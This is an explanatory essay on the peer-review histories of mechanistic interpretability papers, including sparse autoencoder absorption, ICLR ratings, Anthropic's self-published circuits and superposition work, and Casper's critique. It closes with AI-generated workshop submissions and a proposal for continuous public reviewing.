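The revision would not have answered an objection to the paper's scope. According to the forum post, Chanin and colleagues looked only at features of the form "starts with x", and their language-model experiments were still limited to these in June. When readers asked about other kinds of absorption under the forum announcement of *A is for Absorption*, co-author Joseph Bloom described a latent that responded to "assistance" and weakly to "help", and had absorbed both "a" and "h". His example shows that an absorbing latent need not belong to a single word, but the absorbed features are still letters. The artificial experiment gives a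 reason to expect the same problem in other hierarchies, but it doesn't show how common the problem is in them.

One version of the paper had stated the narrower scope in its title, *A is for Absorption: Studying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Splitting and Absorption in Spelling Tasks*. The title on Rigg's list had already dropped "Spelling Tasks". Later researchers have accepted the broader reading. In *C²R* (ICML 2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues described absorption as widespread, attributed it to autoencoders assigning latents inconsistently across samples, and proposed a new form of regularisation to reduce it.

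### Four other papers

ICLR published *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda, according to ML Anthology. Its ratings on Rigg's list were 8, 6, 5 and 3, averaging 5.5, compared with 6.25 for the absorption paper. Rigg describes it as an evaluation based on IOI, the task from Wang's circuit paper. An earlier version appeared at an ICLR 2024 workshop.

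The ratings Rigg recorded don't establish that ICLR preferred the weaker paper. Reviewers may have raised their ratings later, and an area chair can recommend accepting a paper despite a low average rating. If Chanin and colleagues withdrew their paper, ICLR did not choose between the two.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* extended the approach of Marks and colleagues to a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Reviewers rated it 3, 8, 6 and 6. Conmy, Nanda and their co-authors presented it at an ICLR 2025 workshop and published it in the main track of ICML that year.

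ICML also accepted *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), whose ratings on the list were 3, 8, 5 and 3. Paulo's team built open-source software that uses language models to describe latents and then score the descriptions. One of their five scoring methods, intervention scoring, is based on what happens when a researcher changes the latent. Cunningham's team had suggested looking at such effects, and Paulo's team reports that the method can explain latents that existing scores miss.

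In the preprint's abstract, Paulo and colleagues also claim that autoencoders trained on nearby layers are highly similar, and that latents are "much more interpretable than neurons". The abstract in the ICML proceedings omits both claims and ends with the scoring methods and advice on using them, so it concentrates on the tool and makes fewer claims about what autoencoders have found. This may have been a choice about what to emphasise at ICML rather than a retreat, since the preprint's listing still had the longer abstract in August 2025.

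The fifth paper had the lowest ratings, at 3, 5, 3 and 3. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and two co-authors studied the part of a model's activations that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear part of this error. A better search for the right latents at run time barely reduced it, while using the output of autoencoders from earlier layers reduced it more. They revised the preprint in March 2025 and published the paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

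Rigg was far more enthusiastic than the reviewers, and gave the paper 2.9 out of 3. Rigg called the methods and numbers "nothing to write home about" but praised the novelty and relevance. TMLR requires that the evidence support a paper's claims and that some readers would be interested, but not that the paper be important. The paper did better at TMLR than at ICLR, the opposite of what Rigg's view would suggest.

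The criticisms in this table come from outside readers, not from ICLR's reviewers:

| Paper | Ratings on Rigg's list | Mean | Criticism | Revision | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A is for Absorption* | 8, 3, 8, 6 | 6.25 | Scope: only first letters | Artificial features and two more language models | NeurIPS 2025, oral |
| *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits* | 3, 8, 6, 6 | 5.75 | None from Rigg | Workshop version in 2025 | ICML 2025 |
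| *Towards Principled Evaluations* | 8, 6, 5, 3 | 5.5 | None from Rigg | Workshop version in 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
| *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* | 3, 8, 5, 3 | 4.75 | None from Rigg | Two claims absent from the ICML abstract | ICML 2025 |
| *Decomposing The Dark Matter* | 3, 5, 3, 3 | 3.5 | Evidence: unremarkable methods and numbers | New version in March 2025 | TMLR |

### How much disagreement is ordinary

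Of the first 95 rated papers on Rigg's list, 20 had both a rating of 8 or higher and one of 3 or lower. Another paper, on how language models learn hierarchical structures, had the same four ratings as *A is for Absorption*.

The best evidence on how much such splits affect decisions comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2014. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a 2021 reanalysis, Cortes and Lawrence attributed half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores to subjective opinion and concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

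Conferences have since grown much larger. The ICLR post *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (Zou, 2024) reports that submissions rose by 47% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, and says this growth often makes review quality inconsistent. But NeurIPS repeated its 2014 experiment in 2021, when it was already several times larger, and found a similar rate of disagreement.

Chance could therefore explain why the same paper received an 8 and a 3, without any special cause such as hostility to interpretability. If half of the papers one committee accepts would fail with another, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits* could have been rejected at ICLR and accepted at ICML without improving. Chance explains less about *A is for Absorption*, because the NeurIPS reviewers saw a stronger paper and it received an oral, which is much harder to get than acceptance. It also explains less about *Decomposing The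 Dark Matter*, since none of the four reviewers on Rigg's list rated it above 5.

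## Influential papers never submitted to a main track

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, publishes most of its interpretability research on its own website. Five papers published there between 2021 and 2024 shaped much of the interpretability research that ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML later reviewed. NeurIPS and ICML keep most rejections private, so outsiders can't rule out a failed submission. But Nanda, who co-wrote two of the five papers, describes Anthropic as staying out of peer review. Stephen Casper (2024) does too in *EIS XIII*, a post criticising the latest of the five.

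On Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the researchers explain that they published there because they think interpretability benefits from interactive articles. They would once have sent theirs to Distill, an online journal that specialised in them, but it was on hiatus, so they followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who had built websites for his projects. They don't object to peer review in this explanation, but they don't say why they couldn't also submit a plain version. A plain version was feasible, since the induction heads paper exists as an ordinary preprint.

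### What the five papers contributed

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, took apart transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the model's computation splits into separate paths. Let W_E turn tokens into vectors, W_U turn vectors into output scores, and H₁ and H₂ be what the two layers do once their attention patterns are fixed. Then the output is

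W_U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H₁ W_E + W_U H₂ W_E + W_U H₂H₁ W_E

The first term depends only on the current token, so it can capture little more than that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The next two describe attention heads acting alone. The last, in which one head's output passes through another, mattered little in the model studied. The important interaction was that first-layer heads changed where second-layer heads attended. This lets an induction head find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" a more likely prediction.

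Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made a much bolder claim, that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. Across 34 transformers, this ability appeared abruptly early in training, at the same time as the induction heads. When they altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point, the ability moved with them. They graded their own evidence:

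| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weakest for the claim people care about most, which is in the bottom right cell. The paper already tones down much of what a reviewer might have found overstated.

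*Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, showed superposition in networks small enough to study completely. Take two features, x₁ and x₂, which a network has to store as one number, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. To recover each feature, it multiplies that number by the feature's weight and replaces negative results with zero. These are its answers for three choices of weights, when an active feature has strength 1:

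| Weights | Only x₁ active | Only x₂ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 and −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

The second row is superposition, which fails only when both features are active at once. The paper also discussed undoing superposition by finding more directions than the model has dimensions, an idea that led to the work on sparse autoencoders.

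*Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) applied a sparse autoencoder to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and extracted many readable features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers reported features that respond to one concept across several languages and in images, and they changed the model's behaviour by fixing the strength of chosen features.

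### Comments and corrections in place of reviews

Anthropic published comments from outside researchers beneath some of these papers. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested induction heads in two-layer models by replacing their attention patterns with idealised ones. An exact "attend to the previous token" pattern recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the first head. A simple approximation of the induction head recovered about 65%, so the standard description left out a good part of what that head does. Tom Lieberum, who later co-wrote the grokking post with Nanda, found likely induction heads in publicly available models, including GPT-2 XL.

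*Toy Models of Superposition* drew more replications, from researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI among others. Several worked from the description in an early draft, without Anthropic's code. DeepMind's Tom McGrath solved the two-feature case exactly, ignoring bias terms. He found that the third row in the table above can be the best solution when the features are often active together and both matter. The original researchers replied that they hadn't realised this could happen with uncorrelated features.

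Conference reviewers rarely rerun experiments, so in that respect these papers got a more thorough check than most accepted ones. But Anthropic invited the commenters, who were not anonymous and could not delay publication. People who have already discussed a project with its authors are also unlikely to tell them the question isn't worth asking.

Readers and authors also corrected mistakes after publication. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly pairs of attention heads interact by taking the Frobenius norm of a matrix product, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Their software reordered the matrices to save time, which preserves the trace of the product but can change its Frobenius norm. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top left corner and B a single 1 in its top right, AB has norm 1 and BA has norm 0. The bug affected one diagram, where it hid some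 of the interaction between heads. Chris Olah, a co-author, published the corrected plot beside the original. Peer review probably wouldn't have found a bug like this, since it was in a library and the main conclusion still held.

Anthropic presents some of the work on the site as less finished than the rest. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The full papers can also be hard to read. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a three-hour recording, Nanda calls the framework paper the coolest he has worked on, but also long, dense and at times confusing. A page limit and a reviewer's criticism might have made it shorter and clearer.

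### Whether submission is worth the time

Nanda argued in a forum discussion that Anthropic was probably right not to aim for academic publication, which he estimated takes more than 10–20% of a project's time if pursued seriously. He thought posting preprints took little effort and was worthwhile. ICLR had by then accepted his grokking paper, a submission he had mixed feelings about.

He thought the main drawback of submitting, more than the hours it took, was shaping results and narrative to suit reviewers, whose preferences he considered a poor guide to good interpretability research. This does the most harm if it affects which projects people choose. He had decided to submit the grokking work only after doing the research, which limited the harm, though he was still sad that "progress measures" had ended up in the title. He also pointed to Distill as a large effort to influence academia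 that he thought had basically failed. He acknowledged that he was biased against academic publishing, and he had co-written Anthropic papers.

His opponent in the discussion, who helped write a critique of Redwood Research, gave a similar estimate of the time, 10–20%. In this person's experience, however, papers often became much clearer and more rigorous during that time, and the truly wasted work, such as reformatting, took no more than 5% of a project. The two mostly disagreed about what the time achieves. Chan thought better of peer review after the IOI reviews, which supports the critic's view.

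In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends doing the work for its scientific value, then fitting it to peer review at the end, a compromise he says is easier for someone in his position. He complains that reviewers undervalue replications and negative results. But he also says interpretability researchers too often show only that a method works, without comparing it with strong alternatives. Reviewers routinely ask for such comparisons.

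### Casper's criticism of *Scaling Monosemanticity*

Casper's main complaint was that Anthropic hadn't shown that sparse autoencoders beat other methods at any practical task, and had relied on hand-picked demonstrations instead. He thought Anthropic oversold the paper with general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The paper also left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, including a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. In these illusions, a unit seems to represent one concept in the examples a researcher looks at, but the pattern doesn't hold in other text. Casper wrote that peer review normally reduces such faults and that Anthropic doesn't take part in it.

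Two weeks before the paper came out, Casper published ten predictions about what it would achieve, each with a probability. He judged that it achieved three. He scored each prediction with probability p as 1 − p if it succeeded and −p if it failed, for a total of −0.74. This total is the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, so he had expected about 3.74 successes. He concluded that the paper had underperformed, but by this measure the shortfall was small. Everything he had thought more likely than not happened, which suggests that his real disappointment was with Anthropic's priorities.

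Casper also asked whether "safety washing", or using safety as publicity, explained the research better than practical safety work did. He said Anthropic's publicity had led others to claim falsely that interpretability was already solved. One reader answered that Olah's statements and the paper had made clear how much work remained, and blamed the error on the investment firm that had repeated it to governments. Casper called these points "basically fair" but maintained that sweeping claims had contributed to the misconception. Another reader thought it was important to learn whether the method works on large models, and pointed out that independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.

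A reader also asked whether the steering demonstrations counted as a practical task. Casper liked them but thought the team had chosen edits it already knew would work. He suggested starting from a fixed set of edits, such as those in the ROME paper, and comparing autoencoders with the usual methods.

### How the claims fared at conferences

Later main-track papers largely confirmed that induction heads exist. Wang's team found four in GPT-2 small as part of the IOI circuit. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, published at ICML in 2024, describes the evidence for them as robust and accepts that they emerge around the same time as the sudden change in training. It is cautious about the bolder claim that induction heads explain in-context learning, saying only that they "may be critical" for it. Olsson and colleagues had rated their own evidence for that claim with similar caution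 two years earlier.

Ideas from the website led to a correction of a conference paper on Othello-GPT. The paper, an ICLR 2023 oral, found that the model's representation of the board appeared to be nonlinear, which counted against the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* that features are directions. Olah suggested that the model might be using different features from the ones the researchers had looked for. Nanda then found that it represents each piece as "mine" or "the opponent's", not as black or white. The model plays both sides, so the direction that represents a black piece reverses between black's turns and white's. These opposite directions cancel out in a linear probe for "black", but a probe for "mine" works. Nanda reported this in a comment beneath *Toy Models of Superposition*.

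The claims about sparse autoencoders held up less well, although Gao's work on GPT-4 confirmed that the method runs on very large models. In 2024, a reader of Casper's post found text plainly about AI risk among the weakest activations of Anthropic's "AI risk" feature, and worried that features might miss relevant text. Chanin's work on absorption supported that worry. At ICML 2025, Kantamneni's probing study and the steering benchmark *AxBench* compared sparse autoencoders with the kind of baselines Casper had asked for, and the results were mostly unfavourable to the autoencoders.

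His criticism of the evidence was therefore sound, but he seems to have trusted peer review too much. Cunningham's paper passed review at ICLR with an equally bold claim about superposition and no comparison with an untrained model. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*. Two papers that passed review at ICML, one by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) on group operations and one by Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024), gave contradictory accounts of how the same kind of network works. A third paper found that each was partly right, and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Nanda has since said that he felt very confident in the 2023 explanation before follow-up work found a different one.

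### Workshops and AI-generated submissions

Workshops provide some outside review, but their bar for acceptance is much lower than a main track's. The IOI, sparse autoencoder and absorption papers all appeared at workshops before reaching a main track. The field's own Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop first ran at ICML 2024, with 143 submissions, and received 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026.

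The 2026 workshop had room for about 200 posters, a quarter of its submissions. The organisers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted more of them as virtual posters. Some submissions also struck them as "AI slop". Although they were experts, they sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

They ran every paper and review through Pangram, software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Over 90% of spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged, while rejected papers had the most flagged text. Single-author papers, which tended to be flagged more, rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. By those figures, they account for over a quarter of the workshop's growth. One person was first author of six submissions.

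Reviewers used language models too. Pangram flagged at least one passage in half of the 2026 reviews, and it flagged 17% of all the reviews in full. Among 24 heavily flagged papers that had both apparently AI-written and apparently human-written reviews, the apparently AI-written ones gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and Pangram assesses only writing style, so it can't distinguish an empty paper from sound research that a non-native speaker polished with a chatbot. Even so, if models write both the papers and the reviews, and the reviews are lenient, workshop acceptance will be weaker evidence of a paper's quality.

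The organisers suggest publishing authors' names on all submissions after review, including rejected ones, as ICLR already does, so that anyone who submits many careless papers would become publicly known for it. They don't want to ban AI assistance. TMLR, the journal that published the "dark matter" paper, instead uses quotas that allow two submissions a year from an author who writes alone and nine from one who always has eight co-authors.

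### A proposal for continuous reviewing

Lan and colleagues want to supplement peer review with a public platform where researchers can keep checking a paper after it appears. Much of the useful criticism is already in forum comments and social media threads, but newcomers never find it. They cite Variengien's causal scrubbing test of the IOI circuit, which he reported in a comment on a blog post. On their platform, a replication or negative result too small for a paper would have its own page, with code, linked to the claim it bears on.

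They also propose that researchers turn recurring criticisms into short guidelines, such as running a method on a random network before trusting it. A third component would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. An automated system could suggest how much confidence a claim deserves, but people would make the final judgement.

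The comments beneath Anthropic's papers are a small version of this, except that Anthropic chose the commenters. An open platform would avoid that problem but would have to give people a reason to do the work. Lan and colleagues concede that checking other people's results earns little prestige. They hope it will help if reviewers can show public portfolios of their reviews, as programmers show employers their code, but they have no users yet. An open platform would also be easier to flood with generated text than a workshop that can reject papers, so they suggest letting readers hide everything except contributions from verified experts, which would require someone to decide who counts as an expert.
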